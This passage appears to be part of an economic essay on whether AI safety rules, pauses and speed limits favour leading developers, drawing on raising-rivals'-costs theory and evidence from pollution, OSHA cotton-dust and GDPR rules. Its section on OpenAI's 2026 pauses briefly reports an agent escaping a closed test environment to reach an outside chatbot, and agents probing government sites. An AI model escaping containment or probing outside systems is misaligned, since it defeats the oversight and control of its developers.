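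The last condition matters because in a market of identical firms, any of them might be the one to leave. Their model also assumes that a firm avoids the fixed cost by closing down. The cost of running a compliance department next year therefore gives an AI company a reason to leave, but money already spent on training a model doesn't, because closing won't recover it.

A developer accused of wanting a regulatory moat might reply that it would pay at least as much as any competitor under the rule it supports. This is a good defense if the rule raises marginal cost. It is a poor one if the rule adds a fixed cost, such as an audit, because the developer could still gain if a competitor is so close to unprofitable that the cost would drive it out of the market. If every firm can comfortably afford the audit, the leader gains nothing from requiring it.

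Many safety measures are easy to classify as marginal or fixed costs. Monitoring every conversation for misuse costs more as usage grows, so it adds to marginal cost. Testing a model before release is a fixed cost, since it costs about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Hviid and Olczak regard compliance costs as typically fixed, and they warn officials that a company arguing against its apparent interests may be hoping for fewer competitors.

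### Harm to a competitor and harm to competition

A rule can hurt a competitor without helping the leader. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed that courts apply two tests to firms accused of shutting out their rivals. A court would first ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raised the rivals' costs and, if so, whether this allowed the accused firm to raise its price above the competitive level. Krattenmaker and Salop had in mind contracts between firms and their suppliers, but the same tests make sense for regulation.

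A rule that is hard on start-ups benefits no other firm if enough unburdened competitors remain to keep the price where it was. Salop and Scheffman make a similar point about Klor's, an appliance store that accused a rival of persuading manufacturers not to supply it. The boycott could have raised retail prices if Klor's had been a significant competitor in its market. Critics who allege a regulatory moat usually stop after the first test. They show that a rule would be hard on start-ups and conclude that the large companies must benefit, without checking whether the price would rise.

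The rivals do not always lose, either. If barriers keep new firms out and demand is inelastic enough, a measure that raises marginal cost by more than average cost can increase profits across the whole industry. A grandfather clause could do this in a growing market by exempting existing production and making any additional output more expensive. Salop and Scheffman construct an example in which the price rises from 1 to 2.5 and the fringe goes from selling nothing to selling 1.5 units. They call such outcomes more "collusive" than "predatory". A company can welcome a rule that raises its costs if the rule also raises the price it can charge, which is another reason not to make too much of the endorsements Amodei received from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

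Wesley Liebeler, a law professor and one of the theory's critics, objected that Krattenmaker and Salop's second test is unusable because nobody can know what the competitive price is. He also argued that every property right raises somebody's costs. General Motors' ownership of its factories raises Ford's costs, for example, but giving Ford free use of them would raise General Motors' costs. He wrote in *Exclusion and Efficiency* that the real question is "which rivals' costs should be raised".

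A law that requires expensive AI safety precautions raises the costs of developers that were not taking them. Without the law, developers that do take precautions bear a cost that their competitors avoid. Both arrangements favor somebody, so choosing between them requires knowing what the precautions are worth. The formula for θ doesn't measure this, because it covers only the leader's profit. Salop and Scheffman's measure of welfare has a term for effects outside the market, but they mostly set it aside, and those effects are the reason for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

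In *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, Boudreaux disputed that a firm could raise its rivals' costs by cornering a cheap input. The firm needs its suppliers to cooperate, but they would earn more by telling its rivals and letting everyone bid, which would leave no firm with an advantage. This is a serious objection to explanations based on exclusive contracts, but it is much weaker when a law raises the costs. A rival can lobby against a bill, but once the bill passes, the rival cannot escape those costs by offering a supplier a better price.

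Scheffman himself became rather skeptical. One of his early assignments at the Federal Trade Commission was to find an economic theory to support a case against the big oil companies, which had allegedly bought up too much crude oil to squeeze independent gasoline sellers. The companies' documents were full of worries about the independents and hints about how to shut them out. But the independents were gaining market share, largely because the big companies were selling them more and more of their surplus. He concluded that an economist should check the basic facts before looking for a theory.

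Two decades after the original paper, Scheffman and Higgins found no convincing evidence that raising rivals' costs had been a significant problem, except where firms used government or legal processes to exclude competitors. Scheffman and Higgins wanted antitrust authorities to give those cases more attention, but they also warned of false alarms, since ordinary competition hurts rivals too and injured rivals are quick to complain. The theory's best evidence therefore comes from the sort of case that critics of the AI companies have in mind.

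### How well the picture fits frontier AI

Frontier AI has several leading companies rather than one leader surrounded by tiny competitors. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the very front. Behind them is a larger group, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta, whose models are about six months behind the frontier.

A firm with a few large competitors has to consider how each will react, which it doesn't have to do with Salop and Scheffman's fringe. The outcome depends heavily on how similar the products are. In late 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found the leading models to be close substitutes. In blind comparisons of answers, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as in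 Bertrand competition, where firms with nearly identical products undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

In such a market the leader can charge only slightly more than its cheapest close rival's cost. A rule that added 10 to every close rival's marginal cost would let the leader charge about 10 more, a better return than the 5.5 in the first example. But a single equally good rival that escaped the rule would hold the price down, so the burden on the least affected strong competitor matters more than the average burden across competitors. Removing a rival altogether would also be worth a great deal to the leader, since the remaining rivals might stop selling at cost.

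Later evidence suggests that the products differ more than those comparisons implied. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales to businesses and software developers through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. No model was the favorite for every kind of work. A new version of Anthropic's Sonnet model mostly took usage from older Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet never accounted for more than 30% of usage.

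This gives a leading closed-model firm less reason to burden open-weight developers for profit. If a closed model costs 100 and a comparable open one costs 10, a rule that doubles the cost of the open model brings it only to 20, and few customers would switch. The leader would gain much more from a rule that burdened the company whose model is its customers' second choice. This argument does not apply to a rule that took open-weight models off the market.

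Part of this market does look like Salop and Scheffman's fringe. Any company with suitable computers can sell access to an open-weight model. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of the year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. These companies have little power over their prices. If a rule raised their cost per query, they would probably pass almost all of the increase on to their customers. The leader would benefit only to the extent that those customers saw its model as a substitute.

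The values that go into θ are uncertain. Demirer and colleagues use daily price differences between companies offering the same model to estimate a short-run price elasticity of just above one. The elasticity for the market as a whole, ε, is probably lower, because a customer can switch to another supplier of the same model more easily than it can give up AI. OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), also describes overall demand as inelastic, although hobbyists and some developers are very sensitive to price. If ε were 0.5, θ would be 0.71 in the example above, which would favor a leader trying to raise its rivals' costs. But that value of ε is for the short run, and customers may respond more over several years. The rivals' supply elasticity, εs, is even harder to estimate. A company that cannot get more chips will not expand much when the price rises, and a low εs lowers θ.

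Fixed costs are large in absolute terms. Goldstein and Salib estimate that training GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. They argue that these sums are small relative to the market, because OpenAI was probably spending about $5 billion to run its models for users and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. This comparison understates the fixed costs of staying at the frontier because it counts the training of a single model and leaves out the research behind it, which Goldstein and Salib consider a major reason the leading companies were losing money.

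Catching up costs much less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was far better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, though this figure also excludes earlier research. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability has been halving about every eight months. A law requiring $10 million of testing for every new model would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triple the cost of a $5 million one. So a fixed cost that the leading companies would hardly notice could discourage the developers who copy their progress cheaply and keep prices down. The effect would depend on how much those developers expect to earn and whether the law applies to them.

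A leader that benefits from a rule may never raise its price, because prices for AI models can fall quickly. In 2025 OpenAI replaced a model priced at $10 per million tokens of input (tokens are the fragments of words that models process) with a better one priced at $1.25. When prices fall that fast, the leader may instead lower its price more slowly than it would have without the rule. Firms also compete on quality. A rule could delay a competitor's next model by several months without raising the cost of answering a query. The competitor would lose customers, but θ would not reflect this effect, and under a pause competition on quality may matter more than costs.

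The leader also changes often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and the most popular model usually kept its place for only a few months. The lead in consumer chatbots may be more stable, since OpenAI still had far more users than anyone else in 2024, even though several companies had matched its models. Even so, it would be risky for a developer to lobby for a lasting rule that favored whoever had the best model, because a competitor might have the best model by the time the rule took effect. A fixed cost that keeps newcomers out is safer to lobby for, since it would protect the developer as long as it remained one of the few large companies, even if it wasn't ahead.

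## What earlier safety, environmental and privacy rules did to competition

Economists have tested these ideas on the pollution and workplace-safety rules that American factories faced in the 1970s, and on the privacy law that took effect in the European Union in 2018. Several studies have found that these rules hurt small or new competitors. Far fewer have found that the rules helped incumbents (firms already in the market), and other economists soon contradicted one of the best-known of these findings.

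### Small factories under the pollution laws

The United States passed strict laws on air pollution in 1970 and water pollution in 1972. Pashigian (1983), in *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, compared the 20 manufacturing industries that spent the most on pollution control, relative to their output, with the 20 that spent the least. Copper producers spent almost 9% of their value added (sales minus the cost of purchased materials), while jewelers spent 0.06%.

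In the high-spending industries, small plants' market share rose from 25% in 1958 to 30% in 1972, before the laws, but fell back to 25% by 1977. In the low-spending industries, small plants gained share between 1972 and 1977. Pashigian used data on 220 industries to separate the effect of the pollution laws from those of energy prices, market growth and workplace-safety rules. He estimated that without the pollution laws, small plants would have had about 32% of the market in 1977, seven points more than they did. Medium-sized plants took four of those points and large plants took three.

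This is good evidence that the laws hurt small plants more than large ones. It does not show that large plants made more money, and Pashigian says he cannot rule out that the laws harmed both. A large plant might have lost a lot on pollution control but still gained market share because its small competitors closed. The evidence also covers plants rather than firms, and a big company can own many small plants.

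Pashigian suspected that some owners profited, because the federal standards were stricter for new plants than for existing ones. He left it to others to test this.

### How limits and exemptions can raise profits

In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why an industry might prefer a limit on pollution to a tax on it. If firms can pollute less only by producing less, a limit makes every firm cut its output. A cartel tries to do this too, but its members are tempted to cheat, whereas the government punishes firms that exceed a legal limit. The lower output raises the price, and the firms keep the extra money. A tax also raises the price, but the government collects the tax.

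Suppose ten identical firms each make 10 units and sell them for 100 apiece. A firm spends 500 + 5q² to make q units, so it breaks even at 10. The price rises by 1 for every unit the industry stops selling. If the government limits each firm to 8 units, total output falls from 100 to 80 and the price rises to 120. Each firm now takes in 960 and spends 820, for a profit of 140.

To get the same reduction with a tax, the government would have to charge 40 per unit. Each firm would still sell 8 units at 120, but it would pay 320 in tax and lose 180. Some firms would eventually close, and the rest would go back to breaking even. Any limit that let these firms make more than a third of their old output would leave them with a profit, so only a very strict limit would give them reason to object.

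The profit lasts only if new firms stay out. A newcomer that the limit did not cover could make 10 units at a cost of 100 each. Its output would lower the price from 120 to 110, still leaving it a profit, and a second newcomer would bring the price back to 100. The argument is also weaker if firms can install a filter instead of producing less, because the price may not rise enough to cover the cost of the filter.

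Exempting existing plants from a rule is one way to discourage newcomers. Suppose an old plant can make a product for 100 per unit, and a rule that applies only to new plants raises the cost there to 115. Nobody will build a new plant until the price reaches 115. If demand grows, the price can rise that far, and the owners of old plants earn up to 15 more per unit without spending anything to comply. If demand is shrinking, nobody would build a plant anyway, so the exemption saves the old plants the cost of complying but does not raise their price.

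Such exemptions often have an innocent reason, because designing a safety feature into a new plant usually costs less than adding it to an old one. But they also give owners a reason to keep old plants running longer, which can delay the improvement the rule was meant to bring about.

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the largest American cigarette company, openly supported a law with an exemption of this kind. The 2009 law gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. It required the agency's clearance for newer products but let cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 stay there. Philip Morris's main competitors opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law also restricted advertising, which famous brands need less than unknown ones. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites three earlier studies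 that link advertising restrictions to greater concentration in the cigarette market.

The law's details are consistent with the suspicion that Philip Morris wanted protection from competition. The company may also have wanted predictable rules after years of lawsuits, and we cannot tell from its support alone how much it gained.

### Measuring who gained

Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, tried to measure the gains directly. They pointed out that a rule can disadvantage some firms either because compliance costs them more per unit of output, even under equal enforcement, or because officials enforce it more strictly against them. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected small and non-union workplaces more intensively per worker. Pollution rules were stricter for new plants and for plants in areas with clean air, which disadvantaged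 the South and West relative to the older industrial states of the Northeast and Midwest.

Bartel and Thomas used data on American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978 to estimate how regulation affected wages and the return on assets. They measured regulation by OSHA fines and by each industry's spending on pollution control. They also examined whether the effect depended on the size of an industry's plants, the share of its workers covered by union contracts, and the share who worked in the Northeast and Midwest.

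Regulation reduced wages and profits in industries made up of small, non-union plants in the South and West. Unionized and northern industries did much better. At average levels of regulation, the difference between the most and least northern industries equaled 5.4% of wages and 8.7% of the return on assets. The difference between the most and least unionized industries equaled 12.8% of the return on assets. Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionized firms in the north were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of their small southern and western competitors.

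The results for profits are much less clear about large firms than this suggests. Regulation reduced profits in the average industry, and also in the industry with the largest plants, assuming it had average unionization and an average location. The advantage of size stopped growing at about 205 workers per plant. Profits rose in industries that were heavily unionized or concentrated in the north, but large plants alone were not enough to raise them.

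The main weakness is that the data describe whole industries, so large firms could not be compared with their small competitors. Northern industries may also have differed from southern ones in ways Bartel and Thomas didn't measure. They admit their profit data were poor and put more trust in the wage results. Those results suggest that workers took much of the gain, in which case unions might have had a better reason than shareholders to support the rules.

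### The dispute over cotton dust

Textile workers who breathe cotton dust can develop a lung disease called byssinosis. In 1978 OSHA tightened its limit on dust in textile plants. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*, employers had four years to modernize much of their equipment, install advanced ventilation and change how they swept the floors, and had to give workers respirators in the meantime.

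Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, used share prices to test whether investors expected textile companies to gain or lose from regulation. A company has a positive abnormal return when its shares do better than the movement of the whole stock market would predict. If this happens while a rule is moving forward, it suggests that investors expect the rule to be good for profits.

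*Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) summarizes a study by Maloney and McCormick of fourteen textile firms' monthly returns over twelve months, focusing on 1980, when the cotton dust standard took effect. Maloney and McCormick found positive abnormal returns both for firms that used cotton and for firms that used synthetic fibers. This suggests that a costly safety rule can make the companies it regulates richer. But the sample was small, and many other things can affect textile share prices over a month.

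Four years later, *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) reached a different conclusion. It used daily share prices around seventeen events in the standard's history, while the earlier study had used monthly prices around one. No single event had a significant effect on share prices. Together, the events suggested that investors expected the industry to lose money or be unaffected. The best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23% of their market value, and larger cotton firms had no advantage. The 23% is uncertain, but this study is the more convincing of the two because daily prices around many events leave less room for coincidence.

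The industry also behaved as if it expected the standard to hurt it. Two trade associations, the American Textile Manufacturers Institute and the National Cotton Council, challenged it up to the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld it in June 1981. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Textile Mfrs. Inst., Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Court ruled that OSHA did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs, because Congress had told it to protect workers "to the extent feasible". A few big mills in these associations might have been happy to see the challenge fail, but if so, investors do not seem to have noticed.

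*Cotton dust regulation* reports that the standard cost much less than expected, but still far more than its health benefits were worth. One explanation for the lower cost, from Feroz and colleagues, is that the new machinery was more productive as well as cleaner. They compared textile and clothing firms' revenue with their assets and costs from 1974 to 1991, and found that the industry became more efficient after 1981. They also found that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the cost.

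It is hard to know how much of this was due to the standard. The number of firms was falling throughout the period, and foreign competition was pushing every mill to modernize. The Cry Wolf Project accepts that the standard closed some of the oldest and dustiest plants, but thinks they would probably have closed anyway. Foreign competition could also explain why larger mills did not profit from their small competitors' troubles. American safety rules did not bind foreign mills, so imports could keep cloth prices from rising.

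### The European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It affected most websites because they rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and many of those vendors handle personal data.

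Johnson and colleagues used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites, posing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. They did this 14 times between late May and early December 2018. One week after the law took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4. Most of the drop happened within days of the deadline.

The websites cut some vendors more than others. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of all firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17% overall, from 146 to 171, and 25% among advertising vendors. When a site that used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell.

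Compliance costs may have had little to do with this. A website that shares data with a vendor takes on some legal risk, and it may feel safer with a big, well-known company. Customers' preferences can therefore give a large vendor an advantage even if compliance costs it as much as its rivals.

The increase was mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though advertising was still about 6% more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, which may have encouraged websites to go back to their old vendors. The long-run figures are less reliable than the short-run ones because Johnson and colleagues had only one set of observations from before the law and could not find a group of websites that the law had left unaffected. They measured vendors' shares of a market that had become smaller, not their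 prices or profits, so Google could have gained share while losing revenue.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* reports a similar pattern from a longer study of more than 110,000 websites over 18 months. Most vendors lost market share after the law took effect, while Google's share grew significantly.

The law may also have kept new products off the market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter. The number available fell by almost a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to less than 2 million a year later. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had finished an app but decided not to launch it.

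Janßen and colleagues argue that the new apps GDPR prevented matter more than the existing apps it removed. A developer who removes an existing app already knows that few people use it. But nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages half of them will also prevent some hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that GDPR would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

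Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) responded that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then began its first large removal of outdated ones. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the privacy law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps regularly, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, not much more than it had lost before.

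This is a strong objection to blaming the law for a third of all apps disappearing, but a weaker one to the finding on new apps, because the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge did not affect. The decline there began in 2017, however. Developers may have been preparing for the law, as Janßen and colleagues believe, or the app market may have been maturing. Either way, a drop in new apps does not show that the owners of existing ones made more money.

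### What the rules that favored incumbents had in common

Rules are harder on small firms when much of the cost of complying is fixed. Developers in the German survey mentioned legal advice and data protection officers, which a company may need as much for one small app as for a popular one. Bartel and Thomas cite evidence that large plants could meet pollution and safety rules more cheaply per unit of output, and that many small coal mines closed after a safety law in 1969. But large firms don't necessarily gain. Smaller textile companies bore more of the burden of the cotton-dust standard, yet the larger ones don't seem to have profited from it.

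A rule's effect on competition also depends on whether it exempts existing plants and products. Owners of old factories did not have to meet the pollution standards for new ones, and Philip Morris could keep selling its established cigarettes. The dust standard, by contrast, applied to existing textile mills and was hardest on the oldest ones. The privacy law also applied to existing apps.

A leading company has the most to gain from a standard it already meets. Bartel and Thomas argue that unionized firms tended to be safer before OSHA existed, so the agency's rules mainly forced their non-union competitors to catch up. The textile companies had to replace much of their machinery, so they challenged the rules in court.

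Google does not fit this last explanation neatly. Websites favored it when the law arrived, yet France's privacy regulator fined it €100 million in December 2020 over its use of cookies. A company can apparently gain from a rule it does not fully obey, as long as its customers think it is the safest choice and the fines come late.

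## Freezes, caps and speed limits

The pollution and privacy laws raised the cost of supplying a product. A pause on AI development mainly limits how good the product can become, so it can hurt a company badly without raising the cost of answering a query. People also use the word "pause" for both a freeze, which keeps every rival behind the leading developer, and a cap, which gives rivals time to catch up.

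### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A company that pauses alone raises only its own costs, so it cannot meet Salop and Scheffman's condition. Their theory can explain support for a pause only when a law or an agreement makes other companies pause too.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 without any such rule. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first pause, in the summer. For two weeks the company did no reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI was reacting to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that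 monitoring its models added roughly 20% to the computing power they used.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety, although its policy committed it to do so once a model posed a "Critical" hacking risk. Anthropic did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause.

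OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent had escaped a closed test environment and reached an outside chatbot. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says that OpenAI decided never to restart the training run involved, but that ChatGPT and the company's paid service for software developers carried on as usual. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

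Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's 2026 article *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*). They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the two pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total, while Anthropic and Google remained free to train.

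Anthropic then slowed down on its own too. In November it postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). But a model of AI progress from Lifland's group predicts that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

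A company can have selfish reasons for pausing alone, such as improving its reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became interested in the practice once candidates told them this. But this benefit comes from looking better than competitors, so a rule that made everyone pause would remove it.

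### One race under five rules

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability scale, a rival's scores 88, and each company gains 2 points a month. The rival is six months behind, since the leader scored 88 six months ago. Without any rule, they would reach 124 and 112 after a year, and the rival would still be six months behind.

Suppose a rule applies for those 12 months. Assume also that both models cost the same to run, competition keeps the rival's price at that cost, and customers will pay $1 a month more for each extra point. The leader can then charge each customer an extra $12 a month while it is 12 points ahead, and nothing extra once the rival catches up.

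| Rule | Leader after a year | Rival after a year | Gap in points | Rival's lag in months | Leader's extra revenue per customer over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 112 | 12 | 6 | $144 |
| Freeze | 100 | 88 | 12 | 18 | $144 |
| Cap at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | $36 |
| Half speed for everyone | 112 | 100 | 12 | 12 | $144 |
| Half speed above a fixed line at 100 | 112 | 106 | 6 | 6 | $90 |
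| Half speed for the current leader only | 112 | 112 | 0 | 0 | $72 |

A freeze preserves the 12-point gap and gives the leader a year to sell a model that the rival is not allowed to match. The leader earns the same extra revenue as it would without the rule, but it no longer has to build a better model every few months. The rival also saves money on training. Under a cap, the rival catches up in six months. Customers can then choose between two equally good models, and the leader loses its extra revenue.

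Halving everyone's speed helps the leader more than it seems to. The gap stays at 12 points, but the rival now needs a year instead of six months to match what the leader sells today. When the rule ends and both companies return to their old speed, the rival can again gain 12 points in six months.

Critics of a freeze usually say it would lock in the leader's advantage, which is right if the rival was catching up. In the table, the leader would have kept its 12-point lead anyway, so the freeze leaves the gap unchanged. A rival that gained 3 points a month would draw level at 124 after a year, and a freeze would hold it 12 points behind. A rival that gained only 1 point a month would be 24 points behind after a year without a freeze, and would have good reason to want one. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown would strengthen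 the frontier companies just as many others were trying to catch up. This argument depends more on whether those others were actually gaining on the frontier than on how far behind they were.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

The last two rules in the table both slow the leader to 1 point a month, but they have different thresholds. With a fixed threshold of 100, the rival moves at full speed for six months until it reaches the threshold, then slows down as the leader did, and so would any other follower. The rival stays six months behind the leader, even though the gap in points shrinks from 12 to 6.

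A moving threshold, such as "the best model in the world", restricts only the company that is ahead. Its rival doesn't slow down, and has caught up by the end of the year.

A moving threshold is therefore worse for the leader than a fixed one, and it also slows the industry less once the race is close. If the rule continued after the two companies drew level, whichever moved ahead would slow to 1 point a month while the other caught up at 2. They would keep swapping places and average 1.5 points a month each, compared with 1 point under the fixed threshold. A company could also avoid the rule by staying just behind the best model and still sell to most of the same customers.

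### Copying, spare chips and impatient investors

The table assumes that the rival's progress does not depend on the leader's, but a rival can learn from a stronger model by training on its outputs, which is known as distillation. If copying added 1 point a month to the rival's progress, the rival would reach the cap at 100 in four months instead of six. But a rival cannot copy a model that does not exist yet, so one that relies heavily on copying would slow down when the leader did, and might come close without ever overtaking. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues from this that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

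During a pause, a company with customers waiting could also use some of its training chips to serve them, while one with little demand would have to keep paying for idle machines. The day before Amodei's September essay, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had talked to staff about a joint pause. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

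For a similar reason, a limit on the computing power that companies use for research could suit Meta. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's chips from research to running models for users. Leicht adds that cynics might note that Meta is generally better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. But Zuckerberg opposed the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed, so he is not simply for or against slowing down.

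A rule may also stop training but not research, so researchers would have new ideas to use as soon as it ended. Each company in the illustration misses 24 points of progress during a year-long freeze. If the leader then quickly made up half of that and the rival a quarter, they would stand at 112 and 94, and the gap would have grown to 18. A leader with better researchers could therefore come out of a freeze further ahead than it went in.

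The rival might not survive that long. It must still pay for salaries and data centers during a pause, and if it depends on new investment, it may find it hard to raise money without a better model to show. As in Hviid and Olczak's analysis of fixed costs, the leader could gain more from one competitor's exit than from anything in the table. A long cap could also endanger the leader if its investors paid for growth that the cap prevents.

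A short delay did not seem to alarm Anthropic's investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 early on the day Amodei announced the delay and proposed the speed limit, after falling below their initial price of $83 a week earlier. As with the cotton dust standard, share prices around a single event are only weak evidence that investors expected to profit.

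Finally, the table assumes that companies sell their best models immediately. If the leader sells a model that scores 100 but has already finished one that scores 106, a ban on new releases would stop it from selling the 6-point improvement it has already paid to develop. A ban on training would let it release the finished model. In November, as Constantin reports, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and so accepted the kind of loss that a release ban would impose.

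Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that calls for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also give the frontier companies time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models cause. A company whose model stays on top for a year can build products around it and sign long contracts. This benefit would be greatest under a freeze and would largely disappear under a cap, since by month six the rival could offer customers the same thing.

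### The GPT-4 line and the superintelligence ban

The best-known call for a pause was much closer to a cap. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and the strongest on the market, so OpenAI would have had to wait, while Google and Anthropic could have kept training until they caught up.

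If the letter had a bootlegger, it was therefore more likely to be a competitor of OpenAI than OpenAI. Elon Musk signed the letter and later launched his AI company, xAI, that July. He had also warned about AI for years, so we cannot tell from his signature which motive mattered more.

A fixed capability limit affects more companies over time. If a government had made the 2023 letter's limit permanent, it would have banned DeepSeek's cheap V3 model as well as the giant training runs that worried the signatories. OpenAI would have lost its lead first, but the limit would eventually have stopped its cheaper competitors from overtaking it.

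Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

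These provisions would affect the leader differently. A ban on superintelligence alone sets a cap far above anyone's current level, and the leader would reach it first. The ban on precursor traits could set a much lower cap. If that cap stood at 95 in the illustration, the leader would have to withdraw or weaken its best model, while the rival at 88 could still improve by 7 points. Reason's title suggests that this cap would fall below existing models. Only the bill's pause could work as a freeze and so preserve a lead, but it would do little for a leader that had just lost its best product.

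In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Developers that rely most on AI in their own research would lose the most from it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Losing that help completely would nearly halve that pace. A rival that used AI less would lose less, so the ban could work much like the case in the last row of the table. But Google DeepMind also relies on AI this way. The day before Amodei's second essay, it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

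### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes to slow recursive self-improvement without banning it. After developing a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Parekh (2026), in the technology industry newsletter *AI*, notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

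Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times sees the gap between this and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. That is probably right, but we would also expect such a gap from a company willing to wait longer if its rivals had to wait too. A company that hoped to hurt its rivals without waiting itself would be unlikely to start with its own models.

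The proposal's wording allows three readings of "greater", each with a different effect on competition. If each company compares its new model with its own previous one, every company near the frontier has to wait after each big advance, which resembles slowing everyone by the same proportion. The leader would keep its gap and gain time. If the comparison is with the best model anywhere, the rule binds only the company in front. If an agency sets a fixed level of capability, each company starts waiting when it reaches that level.

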